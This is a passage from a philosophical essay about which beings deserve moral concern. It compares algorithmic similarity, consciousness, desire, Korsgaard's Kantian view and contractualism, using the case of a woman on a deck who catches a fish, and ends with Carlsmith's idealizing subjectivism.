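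value of a system = Σ w(interpretation) × V(computation under that interpretation),

where the sum covers all interpretations and the weights add up to 1. He credits Paul Almond with the general idea of measuring how strongly a system implements an algorithm. For the weights, he suggests that w might be proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates a description of the physical system into a description of the computation. Each extra bit halves the weight. An interpretation that needs 100 more bits than another gets about 10^−30 times as much weight, and the wall's toothache would need vastly more than 100.

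A system's behavior also helps determine what its states mean. Tomasik describes a learning program that repeats an action after receiving the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111, then receives 1111, 1011 and 1000 for the same action and avoids it from then on. It is simpler to suppose that numbers beginning with 1 are negative, as in a common way of storing numbers, and that the program was avoiding punishment. If these were ordinary binary numbers, the later rewards would be 15, 11 and 8, and the program would have started avoiding the action after it brought the largest rewards so far.

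Chalmers has a stricter answer to Putnam. He thinks a system runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right states on different inputs, and the wall wouldn't have. Tomasik would let this affect the weights but wouldn't require it. If we run a program that Chalmers would regard as conscious on one input and then delete every branch it didn't use, the shortened program performs almost the same operations when we run it on that input again. Yet on the strict view it should be less conscious, because of what it would have done in a situation that never arose.

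Weighting by simplicity also has strange results, because the simplest computations get the most weight and they are everywhere. Anything that exists both before and after noon can count as a two-state machine that moves from one state to the other. Tomasik hopes that such computations have almost no value, but he doesn't rule out that there are enough of them to outweigh all the animals.

Encryption also poses a problem for the 2^−K rule. Suppose a computer simulates a person in pain entirely in encrypted form, so that nobody can read the simulation without a random 256-bit key. Under the rule, the natural interpretation of the computation could lose weight by a factor of about 10^77 compared with interpretations that don't need the key. But if the person would suffer in an unencrypted simulation, it is hard to believe that encrypting the data helps her. Tomasik could choose a gentler penalty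 for complexity, since he offers 2^−K only as one possibility. He would then be adjusting the measure to fit his judgements about particular cases. That may be sensible, but the measure couldn't then be an independent check on those judgements.

*Algorithmic Similarity* (LukasM, 2019) discusses the same puzzle with a waterfall in place of the wall, and says that no theory yet solves it. In a comment, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggests that a waterfall isn't simulating a human being because no decoding procedure that is both short and quick could extract one from it. LukasM worries that this may depend on how we describe the waterfall mathematically. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* lists three choices that people usually regard as arbitrary: which part of the world to count as the system, which of its inputs and outputs to attend to, and what to take their states to mean.

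I think Tomasik's answer is good enough for the wall, and certainly for the fish. We don't need an exact theory of simplicity to see that the wall's supposed algorithm comes entirely from the list of labels, just as we don't need one to deny that a block of marble is already a table just because someone could carve a table out of it. But the answer relies on our preferring natural interpretations, and Tomasik acknowledges that choosing the weights is part of deciding what to care about.

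### A formula for likeness

Once we have descriptions of two algorithms, we still need to measure how alike they are. Mathematicians have a very general measure for any two strings of symbols. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x|y) the length of the shortest program that prints x when it is given y. If y is very like x, a short program will do, since it only has to list the changes. The *normalised information distance* between them is

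max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

The distance between two strings is close to 0 when each is easy to get from the other and close to 1 when neither helps to describe the other. Suppose x takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but 400 given y, and y takes 800 from scratch but 200 given x. The distance is 400/1,000, or 0.4.

Ming Li, Xin Chen, Xin Li, Bin Ma and Paul Vitányi proposed this distance as a way to compare sequences. The abstract of their paper appears in *Using File Compression to Measure Similarity* (2025). Tomasik uses the length of the shortest program for a different purpose, to weigh interpretations of a physical system. Using the distance as a measure of moral concern would combine the two ideas.

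No general procedure can calculate this distance. To find the shortest program that prints x, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and as *Kolmogorov Complexity Lays Bare the Soul* explains, others may run for an extremely long time before they print x and stop. In practice, people estimate the distance with ordinary file compressors, by checking how much space they save when they compress two files together instead of separately. We often have to estimate what we care about, so this limitation would be tolerable if the distance measured the right thing.

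The larger obstacle is that this distance measures overall likeness. *Information Distance* (2012) describes the underlying idea as "universal", meaning roughly that if two strings are close by any measure in a broad class, they are also close by this one. That is useful for finding unknown patterns in data, but it is a drawback in ethics, where most likenesses are irrelevant. Suppose we had complete descriptions of three brains: mine in agony, mine under a general anaesthetic, and a pig's in agony. The first two have the same wiring and store the same memories, so they are probably much closer to each other than my brain in agony is to the pig's. If I extended my concern according to this distance, I would worry more about my anaesthetised brain than about the pig in agony.

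If we described only the parts of each brain that deal with pain, the pig would probably be much closer. But we would have to know which parts those are, and we can't learn that from the distance.

In her comment on LukasM's post, Kosoy sketches another measure, which she says she had only just thought of. It compares the intermediate states that two programs go through when they always give the same output. Kosoy would call the programs equivalent if, for any input, a simple procedure could reconstruct any part of one program's history of states from the other's, with much less work than running the program from the beginning. This seems to give the result Tomasik wants for the lookup table. The table's history contains little more than a question and a stored answer, so reconstructing the history of a person's brain from it would mean doing nearly all the brain's work again. But the test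 can't compare a pig with a person, because it applies only to programs that compute the same thing.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that to call two things similar is to say almost nothing until someone specifies which respects count, and that after that the word "similar" adds very little. At an airport, a bystander might group suitcases by colour and shape, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, and none of them would be mistaken about which suitcases are most alike.

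By a related mathematical result, the ugly duckling theorem, any two different things are equally similar if every property counts equally. From a human, a pig and a rock, for example, we can form eight groups, including the empty group and the group of all three, and treat membership of each group as a property. The human and the pig are together in two groups, the pair and the group of all three. The human and the rock are also together in two, so by this count the human resembles the pig no more than she resembles the rock. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) presents this theorem and information distance as opposite extremes of a single framework. Short descriptions dominate the comparison at the information distance extreme, while any two things are equally similar at the other.

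Tomasik means similarity in the processing that goes on when we suffer. Goodman's point is that specifying this respect settled most of the question. Someone who says "similar to me in being human" has also specified a respect, and neither he nor Tomasik can defend the choice by pointing out that the beings he includes are similar. But once Tomasik has specified his, whether a fish resembles us in that respect is a factual question, as it was with insects.

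Even "similar in algorithm" doesn't specify a level of detail. Chalmers notes that we can describe the same brain at many levels. At a very coarse level, it has two parts, the left and right hemispheres, that affect each other. Tomasik points out that if we compare only inputs and outputs, the lookup table is equivalent to a person. If we compare the chemistry of individual molecules, only biological tissue will match, so a silicon brain won't. He treats these levels as points on one scale and thinks no fact about the brain makes one of them correct.

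The woman on the deck could exploit this by choosing a level of detail so fine that the fish's brain looks nothing like hers. But at that level her sister's brain won't match hers either, and neither will her own brain from a year ago. To include her sister, she has to ignore many small differences, which may also mean ignoring some of the differences between people and other mammals. To exclude every animal, she needs a level at which all human beings match one another and no pig matches any of them. People with profound cognitive disabilities suggest that she won't find one unless she adds human DNA or ancestry to the description, and those aren't part of the algorithm.

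### Why start from oneself?

Tomasik measures resemblance to his own mind, or to minds like his. One might question this standard, since a creature's terrible suffering doesn't seem to become less terrible because I am built differently.

In *Eigenism* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, bases ethics on resemblance to oneself. To evaluate an outcome, he multiplies how well each being is doing by how strongly it is connected to the pattern that makes the agent who she is, and adds up the results. According to *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a critical response, he measures the resemblance with Shapley mutual information, a quantity from information theory. Hendrycks starts from Derek Parfit's idea that what matters in survival comes in degrees. Parfit used this idea to undermine egoism, whereas Hendrycks treats concern for others as an extension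 of concern for oneself. On his view, we owe more to our families because they carry more of our pattern, and this partiality is part of the moral ideal, not a concession to human weakness.

Tomasik's view is quite different from Hendrycks's, although both start from oneself. My brother and I might share memories, jokes and opinions. These would count for Hendrycks, but for Tomasik they matter no more than having read the same Harry Potter books. On Tomasik's view, a stranger whose pain works just as mine does would matter as much as my brother. Hendrycks's measure also gives each person a different scope of concern, so two people could agree about everything that happens in a fish and still be right to give it different weights.

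A better reason to start from one's own pain is that one knows it best. A child might learn what fire is from a candle, but she shouldn't conclude that a forest fire is less of a fire because it doesn't look much like a candle. Similarly, I can learn what suffering is from my toothache without using it as the standard for how much suffering matters. Nothing can resemble me more than I resemble myself, so if concern were proportional to resemblance, no creature could matter more than I do, however much worse its agony was. Anyone who uses the proposal therefore needs to measure the severity of suffering separately, and use resemblance only to judge whether something is suffering, or how confident to be that it is.

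### Whether concern ever reaches zero

If concern depends on resemblance, does it ever fall to zero? Tomasik and Luke Muehlhauser disagreed about this in a discussion summarised in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016*. Both thought that consciousness consists in physical systems carrying out certain functions, that it varies along many dimensions, and that there is no sharp line between systems that have it and systems that don't. But Muehlhauser thought that a system needs certain features, interacting in the right way, to have any consciousness at all, while Tomasik thought that everything, including electrons, has at least a little.

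Tomasik's argument starts from the idea that "conscious", like "table", has typical cases at its centre. Nothing is infinitely far from that centre, so everything fits the concept to some degree. In an example from Open Philanthropy's notes, a human might fit it 99% and an electron 0.01%.

Muehlhauser called the view a special case of "pan-everythingism about everything" and objected that we don't use other concepts this way. The concept of furniture has fuzzy borders, but an electron isn't even slightly furniture. We wouldn't tell someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine that he should be slightly fond of sea slugs because they are slightly similar to it.

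Tomasik agreed that this would be an odd way to talk, but thought that tiny degrees of fit could matter to anyone who wants as much of something as possible. An agent that wanted to maximise the number of tables would have to decide whether an electron counts as a table to any degree, because the universe contains roughly 10^80 electrons. If each mattered even 10^−70 as much as a person, together they would matter as much as ten billion people. Tomasik did not estimate an electron's moral weight, and it is hard to know what anyone could do for electrons.

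The maximiser shows that a very small weight can have enormous consequences, but not that the weight is above zero. Tomasik argues that everything gets some concern because everything is a finite distance from the centre. This follows only if concern never reaches zero at a finite distance. The rule 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance, never reaches zero. But we could instead choose a limit *D* and let concern fall steadily as 1 − *d*/*D* until it reaches zero at *D*, then stay there. This rule has no sudden jump either, so it also satisfies Tomasik's regularity condition. Muehlhauser can accept that consciousness has no sharp border and still give electrons no concern.

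Something can also resemble a valuable thing without having any of its value. A phone number that differs from your mother's by one digit won't reach her. If suffering requires several processes to work together, as Muehlhauser thinks, a thing could have a few of them and not suffer at all. Tomasik thinks suffering depends less on having every process, and compares sentience to a symphony that continues when one player stops. Neuroscientists can help determine how much the processes depend on one another in animals, but they can't tell us how much to care about a system that has only some of them.

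The two men also disagreed about how to estimate a system's weight. Tomasik suggested some rough guides, such as the size of a program, or the ratio of an insect's neurons to a human's, or the square root of that ratio. With the square root, a brain with a millionth as many neurons would count for a thousandth as much, rather than a millionth. Muehlhauser replied that what the neurons do is more important than how many there are. He wouldn't care at all about a giant lookup table that imitated a human brain, even though it might use far more computing steps than the brain does. Given what Tomasik says about lookup tables, he should probably agree that size is a poor guide when the systems work very differently.

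According to the notes, if Tomasik's concern falls steeply enough as systems become simpler, and he rounds very small amounts down to zero, he could in practice end up with much the same priorities as Muehlhauser. Tomasik dislikes the thought that suffering in fundamental physics might outweigh everything else, and he gives some weight to other theories so that this possibility doesn't settle all his decisions.

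The woman on the deck could adopt a rule like Muehlhauser's and set the limit *D* just beyond human beings. Whether that excludes the fish depends on how she measures distance. If ancestry counts, she can exclude any animal she likes. If she measures only what happens in a creature when it is hurt, a limit wide enough to include a newborn baby will probably include a pig. She would have to look at the evidence about fish.

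## Consciousness, desire, species and reciprocity as criteria

Evidence about fish will help the woman only if she knows what to look for. Algorithmic similarity doesn't give her a criterion, because someone first has to say which similarities between minds matter. Philosophers have proposed several criteria, and most deny that they chose theirs simply because they liked it.

Moral concern is concern for how things go for a being, so it makes sense only if things can go well or badly for that being. Philosophers call such a being a *welfare subject*. Nobody can have this kind of concern for a pebble, because nothing is good or bad for a pebble.

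### Consciousness

Andrew Lee argues in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (2025) that being a welfare subject is the same thing as having the capacity for consciousness. His criterion includes every animal that has experiences of any kind, and would include a machine that had them. He asks whether your houseplant has a life worth living, and whether you are doing better or worse than McDonald's. These questions sound absurd, although we often talk about what is good for plants and companies. The same questions about a pig make sense, even if nobody knows the answers.

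Lee claims that consciousness is what *makes* something a welfare subject. This is stronger than the claim that welfare requires consciousness, because welfare also requires atoms, and nobody thinks atoms are morally important for that reason. He speculates that this is because consciousness concerns how things feel for a subject, while welfare concerns how good things are for a subject. Perhaps nothing can be a subject in the second sense without being one in the first.

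A defender of plants may reply that a tree does well in sunlight and badly when someone uproots it. Lee answers that, in the same sense, a liver does well when its owner drinks less. If we are speaking metaphorically about the liver, we need a reason to think we are speaking literally about the tree. Saying that trees are organisms doesn't help, because bacteria are organisms too, and a machine that felt pain would have a welfare without being one. Lee adds that someone can object to felling trees on the grounds that they are valuable in themselves, without supposing that they have a welfare.

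A more awkward case for Lee is Zero, an imaginary creature that can only ever experience the colour grey. It feels no pleasure or displeasure, wants nothing and knows nothing. Lee's theory implies that Zero is a welfare subject, although nothing could make its life better or worse. He compares it to a photon, which has an electric charge of zero, whereas the colour red has no charge value at all. He adds that a creature whose only possible experience was pleasant, or unpleasant, would be a welfare subject, so it would be odd if the creature between them weren't. His argument seems reasonable, but it makes little practical difference because nobody can help or harm Zero.

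Even if Lee is right about all this, the woman on the deck could accept his theory, admit that things are going very badly for the fish, and give this no weight. Lee assumes that welfare subjects matter morally, and says that nearly everyone agrees. His criterion is better for excluding things from the scope of moral concern than for showing that anyone must include them. It explains why she would be confused if she cared about a pebble for its own sake, but it doesn't show that she is confused if she ignores the fish.

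### Vulcans

Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer used a narrower criterion than Lee. They thought that a being matters morally only if it can suffer or enjoy things. David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, tests this view with creatures he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious and can see, think and plan, but they have no good or bad feelings, such as pleasure, pain or happiness. A Vulcan might spend her life on physics because she judges it important, without ever enjoying it.

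Chalmers thinks that killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive would be monstrous, and that killing a Vulcan is roughly as bad as killing a human. But he thinks we should let a runaway trolley hit five *zombies*, imaginary beings that behave as we do but have no experiences, to save one conscious human. He is unsure whether we should sacrifice a planet of zombies to save a conscious chicken, though he says that in practice he would kill the chicken in case zombies matter.

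Chalmers also has an argument that doesn't rely on this reaction, about people whose feelings are real but extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how losing the last trace of feeling could make them not matter at all. If they matter much less, then actual people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than excitable people, which he also finds monstrous.

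This argument may also undermine Chalmers's own view of zombies. If consciousness also comes in degrees, we can imagine a being that is only barely conscious, and ask how losing that last bit of consciousness could matter so much. Chalmers would then have to give zombies a higher status than he is inclined to, or explain why gradual steps are a problem for a criterion based on feeling but not for one based on consciousness. He could deny that consciousness comes in degrees, but this would commit him to a disputed claim about what consciousness is.

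Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, defends the narrower view. He agrees that killing a Vulcan to save an hour would be monstrous, but he says the same about destroying a rainforest. On his view, a rainforest matters because of what it does for beings who can enjoy it, and a Vulcan might matter in the same derivative way. Chalmers replies that even if we stipulate that the Vulcan's death affects nobody else, it still seems about as bad as a human death. This reply is convincing for this example, since few people would think that a physicist with plans for next week matters only because of what he does for others.

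Smithies has a better objection, which is that Chalmers can't easily explain why consciousness without feelings should matter. Smithies describes a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. The blob is conscious but indifferent to everything that happens to it, and Smithies thinks it clearly has no moral status. Chalmers is unsure about the blob, but he tentatively suggests that any consciousness gives a being some moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status.

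The comparison suggests that the Vulcan's projects are a large part of why it seems to matter. The blob and the Vulcan are both conscious and neither has feelings, but only the Vulcan is trying to do anything. Chalmers points out that neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" from "liking" and think that different systems in the brain produce them, so a creature could want things without being able to enjoy them. But a zombie physicist might also be trying to finish her research. Chalmers allows that she might want to in some sense, and says only that her wants don't seem to him to matter the way a conscious being's do.

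### If nothing settles who is conscious

François Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that consciousness can't have the special moral role that Lee, Chalmers and Smithies give it. If consciousness is an illusion and doesn't exist, as Kammerer believes, then it can't be what makes any being matter. He thinks it would also be a poor criterion if it were a real physical process. His argument from indeterminacy runs roughly as follows.

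1. Minds are nothing over and above material processes.
2. When we attend to our own experiences, they don't seem to be material processes. So if consciousness exists, it differs from what it seems to be.
3. Nothing therefore fits our inner picture of consciousness exactly, and the word must refer to whatever real process best matches the occasions on which we take ourselves to be conscious. This might be the broadcasting of information around the brain, for example, or a pattern of activity in certain neurons.
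4. Other animals have processes that resemble this one in some respects and differ from it in others, and nothing about our concept determines how much resemblance is enough.
5. So in some cases no fact settles whether an animal is conscious, and we can only decide whether to apply the word.
6. A being's moral status can't depend on an arbitrary decision about a word.
7. So consciousness isn't what gives beings their moral status.

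The most obvious objection is to the fourth step. People used the word "gold" for thousands of years without knowing anything about atoms, yet it always referred to one element, and a chemist could discover that a shiny lump wasn't gold. Perhaps "conscious" similarly refers to some natural kind that scientists will find. Following Birch (2022), Kammerer replies in *Materialism and the moral status of animals* that there are at least two candidates, Birch's neural property of mammals and Birch's more widely shared functional property. Both are present whenever a human being is conscious, so we can't tell from our own case which one we have been talking about.

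"Jade" is a better comparison than "gold". In the nineteenth century, chemists discovered that people had been using the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. We now call both jade, but nothing about the stones required us to. If Birch is right, fish are like the second mineral. The uncertainty extends beyond a few borderline creatures.

The sixth step depends on one's view of ethics. Kammerer admits that some anti-realists would accept that moral status is indeterminate, and that a full defence of this step would need more than he provides. Tomasik would agree that we have to decide, as he has long said. Even a realist might not be as troubled as Kammerer expects. If the word "conscious" doesn't settle whether the fish counts, she can ask how averse the fish is to the hook, whether it remembers the hook, and what it will give up to avoid it. She can use these ordinary facts to make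 a decision that isn't arbitrary.

Kammerer's second argument doesn't depend on indeterminacy. We are surer that pain is bad than of almost anything else in ethics, because its badness seems obvious when we attend to it. But if attending to our experiences gives us a partly false picture of them, we should be less confident about this too. Leonard Dung has defended the importance of consciousness against both arguments, and Kammerer replies to him in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024). The second argument seems to weaken one reason for thinking that pain matters without removing others, such as the fact that a man with toothache wants his pain to stop even if his picture of it is inaccurate.

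### A target we didn't choose

Rob Bensinger, who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, agrees with Kammerer that consciousness isn't what it seems to be. But he thinks this leaves less for us to decide than Tomasik believes. He asks us to imagine that we had evolved to care above all about piston steam engines, without knowing how they worked.

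A piston steam engine is a fairly specific machine, though there are many ways to build one and no perfectly sharp line separates it from other machines. We might even end up caring slightly about thermostats or trombones because of some distant resemblance. But a piston steam engine needs a boiler, a cylinder and a piston, connected in the right way. If you assemble these gradually, the machine doesn't work at all for most of the process, rather than working slightly better at every step. So no smooth series of steam engines leads down to a rock.

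Bensinger thinks an admirer who had never seen an engine's parts might suppose that every machine was a steam engine to some degree. He thinks Tomasik makes this mistake about minds. We know very little about how consciousness works in human brains, so it is easy to imagine it fading gradually through chickens and insects to electrons. He expects us to find consciousness in fewer places as we learn about more parts that have to work together.

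On this view, we inherited a set of clues, such as faces and cries, that usually lead us to minds of a certain kind. We care about the minds, and the clues can mislead us. A child who cries over a broken doll will usually stop worrying about its pain when she understands that it can't feel any. Similarly, someone could discover that she had been wrong to care about chickens, or wrong to ignore them. Bensinger thought it between 10% and 40% likely that chickens have minds of the relevant kind. Where the boundary lies is therefore largely a factual question, though what we are looking for depends on values that happened to evolve.

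Tomasik replied, much as he did to Mannino, that pointing at an engine doesn't settle what the admirer loves. She might mean that particular engine, piston steam engines or any mechanical device, and examining the engine won't tell us how far to generalise.

Both of them seem partly right. Bensinger shows that a person can be surprised by what falls within her own scope of concern, which would be impossible if she chose it freely. But a complete diagram of the human mind could still leave her with several machines to choose from, just as chemistry showed that "jade" referred to two different minerals. She would also have to care about the machine. If the woman on the deck cares about her sister because of something that fish also have, Bensinger's view gives her a reason to find out about it. But she may care only because they are sisters, in which case nothing she learned about fish would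 extend her concern to them.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bensinger's colleagues at the institute, also doubt that animals have minds like ours, but for different reasons. Soares's main concern is that the evidence is bad. He thinks our sympathy is poor evidence because we feel it even for stick figures in comic strips. Animals may also behave as we do, for the same evolutionary reasons, without having the experience that follows in us. He gives the example of a person who silently says "I sneezed" to himself whenever he sneezes. We shouldn't conclude that a sneezing dog does the same, because we can explain its sneeze without it. Likewise, unless we know why humans feel pain, a pig's scream is weak evidence that anyone is there to feel it. This argument doesn't show that the pig feels nothing.

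Yudkowsky goes further and thinks that when a pig grunts with satisfaction, there is probably nobody there to feel pleasure, even a simpler version of ours. Similarly, we don't imagine that a small neural network feels pain when a programmer corrects its errors. In Yudkowsky's view, a brain must be able to reflect on itself a great deal before it contains what he calls an inner listener, and pigs probably can't do this well enough.

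But newborn babies don't seem to reflect on themselves much either. Yudkowsky could say that the necessary reflection is automatic and that babies already have some of it, but that would make it harder to be confident that pigs have none. A vegan who read Soares's essay said it did more than any other to talk him out of veganism. But he still thought it more likely than not that many mammals have an inner listener, and that pain would be among the simplest experiences for one to have. Given how little anyone knows about what produces consciousness, the reader's conclusion seems more reasonable than Yudkowsky's.

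### Desire without experience

If it is hard to tell whether a pig has experiences, we might ask instead what it wants. Neil Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, recommends a similar change. He thinks that mental states which may involve no experience can account for much of a being's moral standing, and that there is less doubt about whether insects have them. Kammerer also prefers to start from desires, since we can study them from the outside.

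In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen sets out a simple argument that something could deserve moral concern without being conscious. Anything that we can benefit or harm deserves some moral concern. According to one influential theory, we benefit a being when we satisfy its desires and harm it when we frustrate them. So if something can have desires without being conscious, it deserves some concern. Mogensen doesn't fully accept the argument in this form, but he finds a version of it plausible.

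Defenders of the desire criterion can say that it isn't arbitrary, because it lets each being determine what is good for it. Whether it includes too much depends on what a desire is. Many philosophers think that to desire something is to be disposed to do what you believe will bring it about. On that view, insects probably have simple desires, and some philosophers think Microsoft does too.

Mogensen also objects that this behavioural view misdescribes things we do reluctantly. If you go to a long, boring meeting because you have to, but nobody physically forces you, the view implies that you wanted to go and that going was good for you. It seems more accurate to say that you went although you didn't want to. Mogensen therefore thinks that only desires that involve some positive emotion towards what we want matter for welfare.

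This stricter view excludes corporations, but it also creates a difficulty for Chalmers. His Vulcans have no emotions, so they always act the way you did when you went to the meeting. They judge that physics is important and they do it, but on Mogensen's account they never want to do it in the sense that counts. If Mogensen is right about the meeting, a Vulcan's success in physics doesn't make her life go better for her. That wouldn't make it permissible to kill her, because there may be reasons to respect her choices that don't depend on her welfare.

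The stricter view also makes it harder to have desires without experience, because emotions seem to be things that we feel. Mogensen offers some possible exceptions. We might say that a man has been angry with his sister for years, although he didn't feel angry at every moment, but Mogensen suggests that he may only have been disposed to get angry when he saw her. In a better example, your steering fails at 60 miles an hour, and you concentrate so hard on stopping the car that you may realise only afterwards that you were terrified and had been screaming the whole time.

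His interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raises the most serious doubt about such cases. They may show that a conscious person can have an emotion without noticing it, but they don't show that something that is never conscious could have one. The driver might have been frightened only because she was capable of feeling fear. A defender of unconscious desires can reply that if the fear had its effects on the driver without being felt, the same process should still be fear in a creature that never feels anything. This reply is reasonable only if the driver really felt nothing, and she might have felt the fear without attending to it.

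Lee points out that someone could accept unconscious desires and still think that only conscious beings benefit from getting what they want. A thermostat might want the room to be warmer without being any better off when it is. This position is consistent, and it brings back Chalmers's difficulty with the zombie physicist. We have to either explain what experience adds to the physicist's wants that would make them matter, or accept that we could wrong something that would never notice.

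### What we commit ourselves to by valuing anything

Kantian philosophers usually start from reason rather than feeling or desire, and this has been bad for animals. Birch (2020) explains in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics* that Kant gave fundamental worth to autonomous beings who are bound by moral obligations. His theory doesn't allow for us to owe something to a being that owes us nothing. Christine Korsgaard argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that Kant's own approach should have led him to include animals.

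When I go to the dentist with a toothache, I treat my relief as worth pursuing. I also expect my pain to give other people reasons, such as a reason not to hit me on the jaw. Korsgaard thinks that in doing so I claim that what is good for me is good in a way that gives everyone reasons. Only a rational being can make this claim, so a pig can't. But the things I make it about, such as relief from pain, food and company, are usually good for me because I am an animal with a life that can go well or badly, not because I am rational. My claim therefore presupposes that the good of such a creature matters, and a pig is such a creature too.

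Her criterion includes every creature that has a point of view from which things can be good or bad for it, which rules out plants. She thinks we didn't choose this criterion, because anyone who values her own good has already accepted it. If that is right, the woman on the deck accepted a criterion that includes the fish as soon as she valued her own good, for example by complaining of a toothache.

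The woman may object that in going to the dentist she assumed only that the good of *rational* beings matters. Korsgaard has a strong answer. If the woman learned that she was about to lose her ability to reason but would still have the toothache, she would want the dentist to treat it, and she wouldn't think that her pain would stop mattering.

But the woman could also say that she assumed only that her *own* good matters. One of Street's coherent eccentrics might go to the dentist on that basis and never make a claim on anyone. Korsgaard would answer that reasons are not private in this way, and that we can't value ourselves without recognising the value of others. Street doubts that valuing commits us to so much, and it is hard to see how the eccentric has contradicted herself. The argument is more effective against people who make claims on others. If the woman tells a man to get off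 her foot because it hurts, she is offering him her pain as a reason, and he could ask why the fish's pain isn't a reason too.

### Reciprocity

Contractualists think morality consists of rules that people would agree to. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier considers people who mainly want to further their own aims. They all do better if everybody accepts limits such as keeping promises and not stealing, so each has a reason to accept them as long as the others do. This theory doesn't depend on moral facts beyond our attitudes, but Gauthier doesn't regard its scope as a matter of taste. He thinks morality includes those with whom we can cooperate to mutual advantage, because only they can give us a reason to restrain ourselves.

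A pig can't agree to anything, and a farmer doesn't need its agreement to use it for meat. Gauthier accepts that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside morality as he understands it.

Peter Carruthers leaves animals out for a different reason. In *The Animals Issue* (1992), he considers a contract in which rational agents choose rules without knowing what position they will have in society. Since they are choosing for themselves, they will protect rational agents. One could ask why they should know that they will be rational, or human. If they had to consider that they might turn out to be pigs, they would probably ban narrow crates. Carruthers replies that this would assume from the start that pigs matter, when the contract is meant to tell us whether they do. But we also rely on a moral judgement when we hide the agents' wealth and talents from them, namely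 that it is unfair for the rich to write the rules. It is not clear why we may rely on that judgement and not on one about pigs.

The strongest objection to reciprocity is that it excludes powerless human beings. David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that we should treat them gently out of humanity but that, strictly speaking, we would owe them no justice. Gauthier's theory seems to imply that an empire would likewise owe no justice to a small nation it could enslave without any loss to itself. Most people will conclude that something is missing from the theory, since the enslaved need justice most.

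Carruthers can protect the small nation, because its people are rational and anyone choosing the rules might turn out to be one of them. He has more trouble with infants and people with profound cognitive disabilities, and gives two reasons for including them. First, there is no sharp line between rational and non-rational human beings, so a rule that excluded some people would invite abuse. Second, people care so much about their children and relatives that a society that left them unprotected would be unstable. Both reasons may be good, but they concern effects on other people. If officials could draw the line reliably, neither reason would protect a disabled orphan whom nobody loved.

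Reciprocity also seems to answer a different question from the other criteria. Gauthier's contractors keep their promises because everyone gains, and they needn't care about one another for their own sakes. Even full members of his moral community might therefore get no moral concern in Lee's or Korsgaard's sense. Conversely, a contractor is free to love fish. The woman on the deck can use Gauthier's theory to show that she hasn't broken an agreement with the fish, but that doesn't answer the accusation against her.

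### The criteria compared

The criteria mostly give the same answer for an ordinary adult human, so harder cases show their differences better. For insects, much depends on facts nobody has yet established. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) report in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that Birch counts all adult insects as "sentience candidates", meaning roughly that the evidence is strong enough that it would be irresponsible to ignore their possible suffering. He relies partly on a structure in the adult insect brain called the central complex, which isn't fully developed in larvae. Other theorists think connections across the brain matter more than any one structure.

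Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong estimate that there are about 10^19 insects. If each had a millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences, and we gave concern in proportion to that capacity, insects would together count as much as 10^13 people, more than a thousand times the human population.

A software copy of a human mind that reproduced the workings of someone's brain in enough detail would pursue her goals and keep her promises, so it would meet the behavioural criteria. Whether it felt anything would depend on whether running the right computation is enough for consciousness. People who think that only living tissue can feel will deny that it is.

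The table shows whether each being meets each criterion. It treats the Vulcan as a member of another species.

| Criterion | Infant | Pig | Insect | Vulcan | Software copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any conscious experience | Yes | Very probably | Unknown, perhaps indeterminate | Yes | Disputed |
| Pleasure or suffering | Yes | Very probably | Unknown | No | Yes, if it is conscious |
| Desire as a disposition to act | Yes, in a simple form | Yes | Probably, in a simple form | Yes | Yes |
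| Desire that involves emotion | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No | Yes, if copied emotions are emotions |
| A good of its own, from its own point of view (Korsgaard) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has a point of view | Probably, since it has goals that it values | Yes, if it has a point of view |
| Cooperation for mutual advantage (Gauthier) | Not yet | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it has something to offer |
| Rational agency (Carruthers) | No, but the rules protect it for other reasons | No | No | Yes | Yes |
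| Membership of the human species | Yes | No | No | No | Doubtful, since it has no human body |
| Algorithmic similarity to an adult human | High | Considerable | Slight | High, except for feelings | Almost complete |

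## What it means to choose the scope on reflection

The criteria lead to different conclusions about insects, Vulcans and copied minds, and if anti-realists are right, no fact independent of our attitudes determines which one we should use. A person who just goes by what she cares about now can be mistaken about where her concern should go, even by her own standards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is actually a simple robot that aliens built, and it feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring whether Doggo was happy.

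In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Carlsmith examines a view he calls *idealizing subjectivism*. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would care about it after some process that improves her, such as learning all the facts. The word "because" makes the view anti-realist. A realist may agree that well-informed people would care about fish, but would say they care because fish matter. An idealizing subjectivist thinks fish matter, relative to the woman on the deck, only because she would care about them if well informed. On this view, she can be wrong about the fish even if no moral facts exist apart from her attitudes.

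It is easy to see why Alfred should defer to an improved version of himself, because he wanted a living animal to be happy, and learning about the robot helps him pursue that. It is harder to see why the woman should defer if reflection would give her a concern she has never had. But she probably already trusts some changes in herself more than others. If she apologises in the morning for what she said when she was drunk, she is deferring to her sober self. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles can be. Removing a false belief and supplying a new concern seem to be two such roles, and the first is much easier to justify.

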